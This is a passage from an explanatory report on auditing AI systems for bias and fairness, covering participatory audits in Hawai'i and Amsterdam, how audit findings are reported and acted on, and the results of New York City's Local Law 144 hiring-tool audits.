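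Risk ratings rose with the severity the researchers had assigned to each system, but only by 0.14 points per level on a five-point scale. Participants rated the teaching-materials software 4.00 on average, the same as a system that looks for sex differences in opioid side effects, although the researchers had put the two at opposite ends of their severity scale. Jackson and colleagues conclude that non-experts can tell high-risk systems from low-risk ones, but this is true only as a loose tendency.

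The answers also showed conflicts in participants' values that a count of errors would miss. About 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, yet 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things, so at least 39% must have agreed with both. Some may have been unsure what a "main goal" was, as the researchers suggest, but people may also want a system that does its job efficiently and considers their needs. Most participants (73.6%) rejected the idea that AI should rely only on objective data, so a developer who removed race from the inputs and called the result neutral would not have satisfied them. Eric's concern for housing and jobs may have nudged participants towards such answers.

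The groups that participants recognised as at risk were not always the ones they wanted designers to prioritise. They named veterans and parents relatively often as people who might be harmed, but chose them less often as a priority. The reverse was true of poorer people. Jackson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between awareness and action. The evidence is thin, because chance often produces differences as large as the ones they report. The question about priorities also asked for the most important group, and a person can sensibly recognise five groups as at risk and put one first. An auditor should ask both questions and not treat a low priority as a sign that a harm is minor.

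### Teachers in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there now prepare lessons with AI. In March 2025, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 educators at two primary schools on O'ahu, one of which teaches a programme in Hawaiian. The participants discussed real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, then sketched tools that would help them catch problems. They raised five concerns about cultural representation:

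- **Errors.** ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about Māui.
- **Superficial depiction.** A maths problem set in Honolulu was about picking pineapples, a fruit tied to plantations and colonisation. Participants would have preferred taro.
- **Western narratives.** Accounts of Hawaiian history gave the US government's view and left out Queen Lili'uokalani's.
- **Lack of diversity.** Pictures of a classroom showed only Polynesian-looking children, though one teacher estimated that 30% of pupils at the school were white.
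- **Culture framed as past.** A "modern classroom" looked like one from the 1980s, and a traditional way of fishing first appeared as an old-fashioned line drawing.

The researchers chose the pineapple problem and the classroom pictures, so the list partly reflects their choices. But half the participants had already seen biased output in their own work.

Teachers sketched tools that would trace sources, show which perspectives an answer included, and flag problems, partly so that pupils could learn to spot them. Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations, so some teachers wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person. An auditor who only checked whether a citation existed would have missed the information these teachers needed to trust the source.

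Most participants found the pineapple problem offensive, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. Teachers in that workshop had never heard of the bamboo stamp that an image generator had drawn incorrectly. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop predicted that newcomers from the mainland would use such a picture without questioning it. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose levels of trust, in which less experienced people flag outputs and people with more cultural knowledge review them.

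The workshops disagreed about who should run such a tool. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. Some teachers were already reluctant to put Hawaiian-language materials online because hostile people might twist them, so the researchers recommend storing sources and reports locally. They had set out to build a general tool for the whole of Hawai'i but gave up the idea after the workshops. Nobody has tested the design they sketched instead, so the study is evidence only of what these teachers want.

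The teachers mainly wanted to decide whether a lesson was fit for their class, or whether to use AI at all, and they largely had the authority to do so. They rarely asked for influence over AI companies.

### Amsterdam's council of welfare clients

Welfare clients in Amsterdam had no such control over Smart Check, the city's model for choosing which benefit applications to investigate. They did have a Participation Council of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. City staff first presented the project to the council in autumn 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by three news organisations. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

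The city describes their reasons on openresearch.amsterdam. They thought it was discriminatory to treat age, among other things, as a sign of possible fraud. They also thought the city was using too much personal data to catch very few people, since by their figure only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They objected, too, to the city running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

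The city answered the first objection by removing age and some other variables. It also took more care to show that it used personal data responsibly. But it refused the main request, and in 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Elected city councillors also had no vote on the pilot beforehand, because they learned of it only in the month it was due to start.

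In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the elected councillors later agreed. The welfare clients had warned of this risk, but their letter may not have ended the project. The alderman acted 20 months later, after the pilot had gone badly and an outside adviser had also called for a stop. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the clients changed the model's inputs but could not stop the trial.

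The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. Nothing in the decision suggests a link with Smart Check. Under the 2025 rules, the city must expressly weigh any advice that the successor council submits on time, but may reject it. The city also appoints the council's members and chair.

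### Audits led by users

People who use a system every day can audit it together without being invited, and they come across failures that an expert would not think to test for. WeAudit, a tool for examining image generators, divides the work into exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. A user might try several prompts, notice that every "nurse" has the same style of dress or skin colour, compare the pictures with personal experience and file a report, which others then discuss and try to reproduce. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes a field study lasting several weeks in which users found subtle failures and practitioners considered their reports actionable. The practitioners also expressed interest in using such reports regularly, though this is weaker evidence than a corrected product would be.

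Companies sometimes ask people to look for bias in their systems, as Twitter did in 2021 with a "bias bounty" for the software that cropped its pictures. Communities can also collect evidence themselves. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system in which people donate their real conversations with a chatbot and record what they were trying to do and whether it worked. Without these notes, an auditor might count a fluent answer as a success even though it was useless to the person who asked.

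Like the flags in Singapore's exercise, user reports don't show how common a failure is, and no group of users can try every input. Users may also misjudge the cause of a failure. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites research showing that crowd participants can rely on folk theories of how software works. An auditor can treat each report as a hypothesis to test. If several users say a chatbot gives worse career advice when they mention a disability, a paired test with and without that detail can show whether they are right.

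#### When the system adapts to each user

Paired tests usually begin with a fresh conversation, but many chatbots now adapt to what they have stored about a person. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that auditors must therefore examine the interaction itself. Cha focuses on harms that people feel and can report, leaving aside slurs and other content that almost everyone condemns. Cha objects to the common assumptions that an auditor can define such harms outside real use, that members of a group experience them alike, and that they stay the same over time. For example, someone may at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their culture but later feel that it has reduced them to a stereotype, even though no single suggestion would fail a test.

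Cha argues that if a chatbot has to learn each person's limits, people far from its defaults will have to correct it more often, and reveal more about themselves, to get the treatment that others receive from the start. Cha would instead let users mark a harmful moment as it happens and explain it if they wish. They could also adopt, change or reject descriptions written by others, so they wouldn't have to explain everything themselves.

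Cha's position paper includes no experiment, and Cha acknowledges that harms which differ between people and change over time are hard to measure. Auditors still need fixed tests to compare versions of a product. OpenAI's test of whether answers change with a user's name covers a small part of personalisation, but it can't detect effects that build up over months. To find those, auditors need reports from long-term users who have agreed to share them.

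### Who speaks for a group

People who volunteer for an audit may not be typical of their group. *Queering the Audits* (2026) recruited 16 people at a single conference and did not record their demographics, so it could not assess how well the workshop covered, for instance, queer people who also belong to an ethnic minority. The Hawai'i teachers chose to stay after school to talk about AI, so teachers who oppose it may not have taken part.

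How representative the participants need to be depends on the task. One person, typical or not, can discover a real fault, and others can then check it. But 16 volunteers can't establish how many people a fault affects or consent to a system on behalf of everyone else.

Jackson and colleagues found no significant link between people's risk ratings and their gender, age, income or minority status. They suggest that audits should focus on discussion and less on demographic representation. The Hawai'i workshops are a reason for caution, because participants' ability to see a fault depended on their cultural knowledge. Recognising a badly drawn bamboo stamp takes more of that knowledge than judging from a short description whether a housing system is risky.

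It would also help to know whether affected people find harms that experts miss. Many researchers report that they do, and some findings from Singapore's exercise suggest the same. But *Queering the Audits* did not include an expert audit of the same systems, and it says it can't claim its method is better.

### Recording disagreement

Averaging ratings can hide disagreement among participants. In a hypothetical example, a school asks 12 people to rate two AI-written lessons about a local festival from 1 (no problem) to 5 (unacceptable). Six grew up with the festival and six moved to the area later.

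| Lesson | Grew up with the festival | Moved to the area later | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3.0 |

The averages are the same, although everyone finds lesson A mediocre and half the panel finds lesson B close to unacceptable. Suppose the school had decided beforehand to reject a lesson if at least four people in either group rated it 4 or 5. Lesson A passes and lesson B fails. The school then keeps a record of lesson B:

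Four people objected that the lesson treats a religious ceremony as a costume party, and two objected that it describes the festival as something people used to do. As reasons for accepting it, five people said the dates and place names are correct, and one said pupils would enjoy it. After discussion, two newcomers changed their rating from 1 to 4, and one person who grew up with the festival changed from 4 to 3 because the teacher could correct the tense. The others kept their ratings. The head teacher rejected the lesson under the rule, but four newcomers still think a short correction would have been enough.

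The record keeps both the first and later ratings, so a reader can see whether people changed their minds for a stated reason or the minority gave in. Someone who disagrees with the school's rule can apply a different one to the same ratings. If a group is very small, the school should publish the reasons but not the individual ratings, because colleagues might work out who gave which rating.

### Participation without influence

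A consultation can make a project look legitimate even if it changes nothing. Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about a child-welfare risk tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a police surveillance programme in Detroit, and Oakland's law on police surveillance technology. In Allegheny, decisions about buying and designing the tool had narrowed the options before any consultation began. In Detroit, officials documented a full consultation process that left the programme unchanged. Oakland did better, though its law has an exception for urgent circumstances that campaigners for the law recognised as a loophole.

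Pandey and Saxena blame the way institutions keep records. The forms have room for attendance figures and coded comments but not for a demand not to use the system, so that demand goes unrecorded. They picked the three cases to illustrate different versions of the problem, so the study can't show how common it is. Amsterdam only partly fits their theory. A summary on openresearch.amsterdam describes the clients' contribution as "valuable input", and the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry lists the impact assessments but not the objection. But the city's longer account reports that the clients wanted the project stopped. The city had understood the refusal and was free to ignore it, so better records alone would not have helped.

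An organisation can at least tell participants in advance what they can influence. IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute in Munich, concluded from workshops with Amsterdam residents that clear objectives are essential to keep participants' expectations realistic. The invitation should state which decisions are still open, who will make them, and what happens if participants reject the system. For example, a city could promise that elected councillors will vote before any trial that its advisory council opposes.

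Participation also takes time, much of it from people who have little to spare. Amsterdam's clients gave up on the project after six months. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted". For the organisation, the cost can be small compared with the rest of a project. Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on a consultancy, and it had heard the clients' objections after three meetings. Stopping then would have saved part of that money. The city would have missed the tests that revealed bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but it could have audited those decisions separately without building a model.

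## Reporting findings and making them lead to change

Most people affected by a system learn about an audit only from its report, if at all. The report therefore has to give outside readers enough information to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

### What a report has to contain

The table lists what the report on the bank's hiring software should include.

| Item | What to state | The risk of leaving it out |
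|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings and cut-off score | Readers apply the result to different software |
| Criteria | Each criterion and the date the bank fixed it | The bank could have moved the threshold after seeing the results |
| Data | The source of the records and the dates they cover | Nobody can tell whether those applicants resemble today's |
| Group sizes | Applicants and interviews in each group | Readers can't recalculate a ratio or try another measure |
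| Missing data | How many applicants gave no sex or age, and how many of them got interviews | The missing people might reverse the result |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each ratio | A chance result looks firm |
| Failed tests | Every test the auditor ran, whatever the result | The bank publishes only the passes |
| Limits | The auditor's access, and what the tests cannot show | Readers take a narrow pass for a general one |
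| Money | Who chose and paid the auditor, and who could edit the report | Readers can't allow for a conflict of interest |

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard template for much of this information. Auditors who use it also justify their methods and state their assumptions and the conditions under which their findings expire. The researchers scored how fully 20 reports on advanced AI models disclosed such details. Only three gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, and only seven about the evaluators' access and resources.

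Many of those reports came from the developers themselves and few were about fairness, so they are weak evidence of what fairness auditors disclose. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a report stating that it had no outside review, and explaining why, would have received full marks on that item. A poor audit can therefore still have a fully completed template, though the completed template makes the audit's faults easier to find.

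### One finding, written twice

The bank's software passed when the auditor compared all women with all men, but failed for women aged 50 or over. A bank that wanted to reassure the public might publish this:

> An independent audit has confirmed that our recruitment software is fair to women. Its impact ratio of 0.92 comfortably exceeds the required 0.8. Results for some smaller groups varied, as is normal.

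The ratio is correct, but the last sentence hides the failure. Nobody could tell from this paragraph which group did badly, how many people it contained or who paid for the audit. With invented details added, a usable version might read:

> Finding 3 is that the software failed the criterion that the bank published on 1 September 2026, before the auditor received any records. The criterion requires each group's interview rate to be at least 0.8 times the highest group's rate. The auditor tested version 4.2 at its default settings on applications from September 2025 to August 2026. The software selected 24 of 200 women aged 50 or over (12%) and 160 of 800 men under 50 (20%) for interviews. The other two groups also had rates of 20%. The impact ratio for older women is 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.90. Another 46 applicants did not state their sex or age, and six of them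 got interviews. Even if all six were older women, the ratio would be no higher than 0.75. The auditor did not assess applicants' qualifications, so this finding does not explain the gap. The bank chose and paid the auditor and supplied the records. It could correct factual errors in the report but could not change the verdict.

Because the interval extends above 0.8, the software would have passed a more lenient rule that fails it only if the whole interval is below 0.8. But the bank would have had to choose that rule before the test.

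### After a failed test

The bank's next step depends on the cause of the gap. If the auditor traces it to low scores for career breaks, the bank can retrain the software without that information, but it then has to repeat every test, including those the old version passed. When Amsterdam corrected Smart Check for nationality, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The bank could also keep the software and narrow its use, for example by letting it recommend applicants but not reject them. Adding a human reviewer may not help. Doctors did not correct the bias of the health-cost algorithm, and DUO's staff made the disparity in its checks worse. If the bank relies on human review, the auditor should measure the final decisions as well as the software's recommendations.

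None of these changes helps the people the bank has already turned away. If the software had selected 20% of the 200 older women, it would have chosen 40 instead of 24, so about 16 of them missed an interview. The bank can't know which 16, but recruiters can reconsider all 176 rejected applications. If the jobs are gone, the bank could offer money, as the Dutch government did for DUO's students.

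The remaining option is to withdraw the system, which makes sense when repairs keep failing or the task wasn't worth automating. Verma and colleagues report that Twitter stopped using its image-cropping algorithm for most previews and showed whole pictures instead.

Someone has to check that the bank does what it chose to do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for a different kind of audit, describes a procedure that would also suit fairness audits. Each failed finding comes with a deadline and a statement of which part of the organisation it affects. When the organisation believes it has fixed the problem, the auditors return to verify the repair, and any restrictions stay in place until they have done so. The proposal limits this second visit to the repair itself, which is too narrow for a fairness audit because a repair can shift errors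 onto another group.

### When an audit goes out of date

A finding applies to one version of a system, used for one purpose on one population. Staufer and colleagues suggest that findings may expire after substantial further training or a change in the system's components or where people use it. For the bank, a new cut-off score or a decision to use the software for promotions would be enough to make a finding expire.

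A change in the applicants can matter just as much, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software selects one in five applicants without a long career break and none with one. If 10% of women and 5% of men have had such a break, the selection rates are 18% and 19%, and the impact ratio is 0.95. The bank then advertises to parents returning to work, and the share of female applicants with a long break rises to 40%. The selection rate for women falls to 12% and the ratio to 0.63.

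Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want regulators to require a new assessment after any material change or serious incident. That works only if somebody notices the change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly tested how language models handled social issues in the summer of 2025 and found changes the companies had not announced. The paper also notes that most audits are still one-off evaluations. An audit report should therefore also have a fixed expiry date, in case a supplier changes its model without telling its customers.

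Repeated tests can also show whether a fix lasts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which concerns social media platforms, recommends running automated tests for weeks or months to see whether a change has improved compliance. It warns that these tests are technically demanding and that current ones are often hard to replicate.

### Whether audits change systems

The clearest evidence comes from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), a follow-up to *Gender Shades*. The *Gender Shades* researchers sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017, and the companies' names became public about seven weeks later. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions of the three companies' products on the same portraits. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

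| Product | Named in the first audit | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

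All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, to between about 0.5% and 4.4%. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%. Their 2018 error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the researchers did not choose the companies at random, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. But the improvement was greatest for the group the audit had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. The audit very probably caused at least part of the change.

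In its own test, IBM measured a new error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its product gave with more than 99% confidence. A reader who saw only the two percentages could not have reconciled them.

#### Repairs limited to what auditors measured

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports an October 2019 test of three companies' products on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 in each combination of sex and lighter or darker skin. When the products guessed sex, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst group was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, both of which had already been publicly audited, and 19.10 for Clarifai, which had not. When they guessed age, the gap was 29.47 points for Microsoft, 29.10 for Amazon and 11.21 for Clarifai.

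The companies seem to have fixed mainly what auditors had publicly measured. The study used only 20 celebrities per group, so the exact gaps are uncertain, and it has no earlier figures for age. Its results are still a good reason not to treat a vendor's success on a well-known test as evidence about its other products.

#### Which kinds of audit had consequences

Birhane and colleagues compared the outcomes of audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. Journalists' audits had the most visible results. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, two American newsrooms, inspired legal and regulatory action, including a settlement that made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. Campaign groups often succeeded through the courts. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare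 cuts that an algorithm had calculated for people with developmental disabilities.

Academic audits often had unclear effects, although *Gender Shades* was a major exception. The effects of consultancies' work were mostly unknown, partly because companies rarely publish it. Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goals, target, scope and communication matter more than who carries it out. Audits that name a company and make specific demands are harder to ignore.

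Their ranking is rough. They judged journalism by two of its most prominent newsrooms and academia by 341 papers, which favored journalism. They also counted media coverage as impact, which is an easy standard to meet. Later evidence is mostly individual cases. Verma and colleagues present Twitter and DUO as examples of audits that led to change, but successes chosen as examples can't show how often audits fail.

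### Audits as a seal of approval

An audit can also help a company avoid change. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its tools and defined the scope itself. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the analysis, according to Birhane and colleagues. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission.

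The 2026 ICLR Blogposts essay *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that such outcomes follow from how audits are usually set up. The company pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to choose measures that the system will pass. The auditor examines the software apart from the history and institutions that shaped its data. The company can then cite the report as proof of diligence, even if nobody has to act on the findings, while regulators and the public lose interest.

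The essay is right about the incentives, but its claim that audits fail to prevent harm is too broad, given the changes at Microsoft and Face++. Its examples also need checking. It says that developers removed race from a biased health algorithm's inputs after an audit, but the health-cost algorithm had never used race.

Ragnedda and Ruiu make a more precise criticism. Somebody decides what a system should predict, which is often a political choice. Developers turn that choice into a technical target, auditors test whether the system meets it fairly, and the institution presents the result with the authority of an audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" and stress that it doesn't require any dishonesty by the auditor. They propose a "power test" with four questions, which in outline are:

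- Who chose the objective, what alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without AI?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and could the institution change suppliers or stop using the system?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors, delays and cost of appeals?
- Who can challenge a decision, reach a responsible human and get a timely remedy?

For the bank, the third question would reveal a burden that impact ratios don't measure. The software may save recruiters time while rejected applicants spend time on appeals.

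Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that auditors have no mandate to make public policy. They argue that the objective is already a policy choice, and that the auditor's job is to expose that choice and leave the decision to legislators, courts and the people affected. This division of work is sensible, but it also means that a power test, like any other test, achieves little if the people with authority ignore the results.

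### How far better rules can help

Fixed criteria, publication and outside review would reduce many of these faults, but a bank that fixes its criterion in advance can still choose an easy one. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, warns that a poor audit can lend credibility to an inadequate system. It cites New York City's hiring audits, which can satisfy the law without fully assessing bias.

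Publication helps most when the report includes the counts for each group. Amsterdam's counts let outsiders calculate measures that the city had not chosen, including some on which its model did badly. But outsiders need time and skill to do these calculations. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, objects that audits put the main burden of holding companies to account on those with the fewest resources.

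An outside reviewer can catch arithmetic errors, missing groups and a misleading summary. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also have regulators set minimum methods, approve auditors and require them to disclose financial ties. These measures make it harder to present a bad result as a good one. They do not settle whether anyone should use the system, unless the criteria include that question and somebody has the power to act on the answer.

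Some software guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and public audits pushed companies to make it more accurate for darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* argues that even an accurate product can harm transgender and non-binary people, and that auditing such a task can make it seem normal. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Microsoft suspended sales to the police, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Campaigners had cited the audits in their demands, but the companies acted during nationwide protests for racial equality, and no audit criterion had required them to stop.

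## What New York City's mandatory hiring audits have shown

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Under Local Law 144, employers must publish an audit before using certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Researchers and state officials have since examined the results.

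### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool". An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the year before its use, and employers and agencies must publish a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that they will use it and which characteristics it will assess.

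The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that score applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor calculates the ratios from the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The published summary must include the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.

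An auditor doesn't count as independent if it has helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if it currently works for or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The company may still choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum score that a hiring tool must reach in its audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of frequently asked questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that employers don't have to take any particular action after a bad result. In one of the rule's worked examples, an imaginary employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the law, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. Laws against discrimination still apply,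 but the city's Commission on Human Rights, rather than the department, handles those complaints.

The audits do not have to cover age or disability. If the bank in the earlier examples hired in New York, its audit would report a ratio of 0.92 for women and could leave out the ratio of 0.60 for women aged 50 or over.

A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. An employer that also failed to notify applicants could owe more, because a missing notice is a separate violation.

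### How an employer decides whether its tool is covered

The law applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rule defines this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters.

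Suppose two banks buy the same program to help shortlist applicants. The first gives the program's score 40% of the weight, and the application form and a written test 30% each. The second gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Only the first bank needs an audit, because its score counts for more than any other factor, although the program may disadvantage the same people at both banks. Wright and colleagues point out that coverage can depend entirely on how an employer describes its own process, and that the law offers no formal way to challenge that description.

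Software that searches stored résumés or invites people to apply is also exempt, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

The definition was controversial from the start. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2023), a law firm's note on a public hearing that January, lists it among the main subjects of the comments. Later research, cited in a study of the published audits, found that industry lobbying had shaped it. The three-part test is in the department's rule, not the City Council's law, so the department could widen it without new legislation.

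### How many employers published an audit

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The study can't establish whether the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no report were breaking the law. Some may use no hiring software, or may use it in a way the rule exempts. Some may have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look, or sent their notices by email. These employers may have done nothing wrong. Others may never have heard of the law, may have been using a tool while still looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the results to themselves. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where the public record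 doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence in a rejected applicant's discrimination suit, which can cost an employer far more than the city's fines. Employers with good results take less risk by publishing. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may be part of the reason. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

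### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the audits. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination in hiring. The team searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, had published an audit.

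The search for audit reports took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The researchers found no 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, though an employer that had stopped using its tool would not have needed one.

#### Low impact ratios

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the students' reports, in which 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8, because an audit can contain many ratios. A full audit has 23: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. If each had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 60% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

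The 53% is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially since some of the groups are small. Every low ratio came from comparing groups by race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the White rate. The remaining sets had no clear pattern.

Many auditors also seem to have misapplied the formula. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. The researchers attribute these ratios mostly to different views about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law also requires employers to publish the date they started using the tool, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of the audits.

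#### Other employers' data

The rule lets several employers pool their records in one audit. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but the rule sets no minimum share. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports that different companies had posted, and think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely published figures from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. This can be legal, but a rejected applicant learns little from such figures about how the company used the software, especially since employers often set their own cut-off scores.

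The use of the median causes a similar problem. In an invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. The employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, of whom 15 are men and five are women. The impact ratio for interviews is therefore 0.33, but the published audit doesn't have to mention it. Before the rule became final, the audit firm Holistic AI warned the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that the measure can be misleading when scores cluster around two separate values. The comment is on the department's page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

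#### Invented data

If an employer has too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", meaning data that didn't come from real use of the tool. About 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratios reflected chance rather than the hiring software. In others, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

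The department set no standards for test data, to allow flexibility while the field was developing. It requires only that the summary explain where the data came from and why the auditor used it. An employer could therefore meet the city's data requirements with an audit that contains no information about the employer's tool.

Some companies nevertheless advertised their results as proof of fairness. One dashboard based only on test data showed every result in green. One auditor rated its clients' tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

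### What missing demographic data can hide

In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. The rule requires auditors to count these people but leaves them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could matter. For any one group, the lowest and highest possible selection rates are:

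lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Both formulas count all the unknown applicants as members of the group. The first treats them all as rejected by the software, and the second treats them all as selected. Dividing each result by the rate of the most selected group gives the limits of the impact ratio.

Suppose software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.80, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Following the researchers' method, the table keeps the men's rate at 50%.

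| Assumption about the 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 ÷ 100 = 40.0% | 0.80 |
| All are women, none selected | 40 ÷ 120 = 33.3% | 0.67 |
| All are women, all selected | 60 ÷ 120 = 50.0% | 1.00 |
| Ten are women, none of them selected | 40 ÷ 110 = 36.4% | 0.73 |
| Ten are women, all of them selected | 50 ÷ 110 = 45.5% | 0.91 |

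The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0 if the men's rate is held fixed. This simplification makes little difference. If some of the 20 were men and the software had selected all of those men, the lowest possible ratio would fall only to 0.66.

When the researchers assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which they admit is unlikely, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. When they instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, as in the last two rows of the table, the share fell to 28%.

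Both figures are worst cases, not estimates of how many tools really had a ratio below 0.8. Even the milder assumption gives a lower limit only by supposing that the software rejected every unknown applicant in the group. The figures do show that a published ratio above 0.8 often doesn't rule out a true ratio below it. This uncertainty is greatest for very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, where a few unknown applicants can change the ratio by a large amount.

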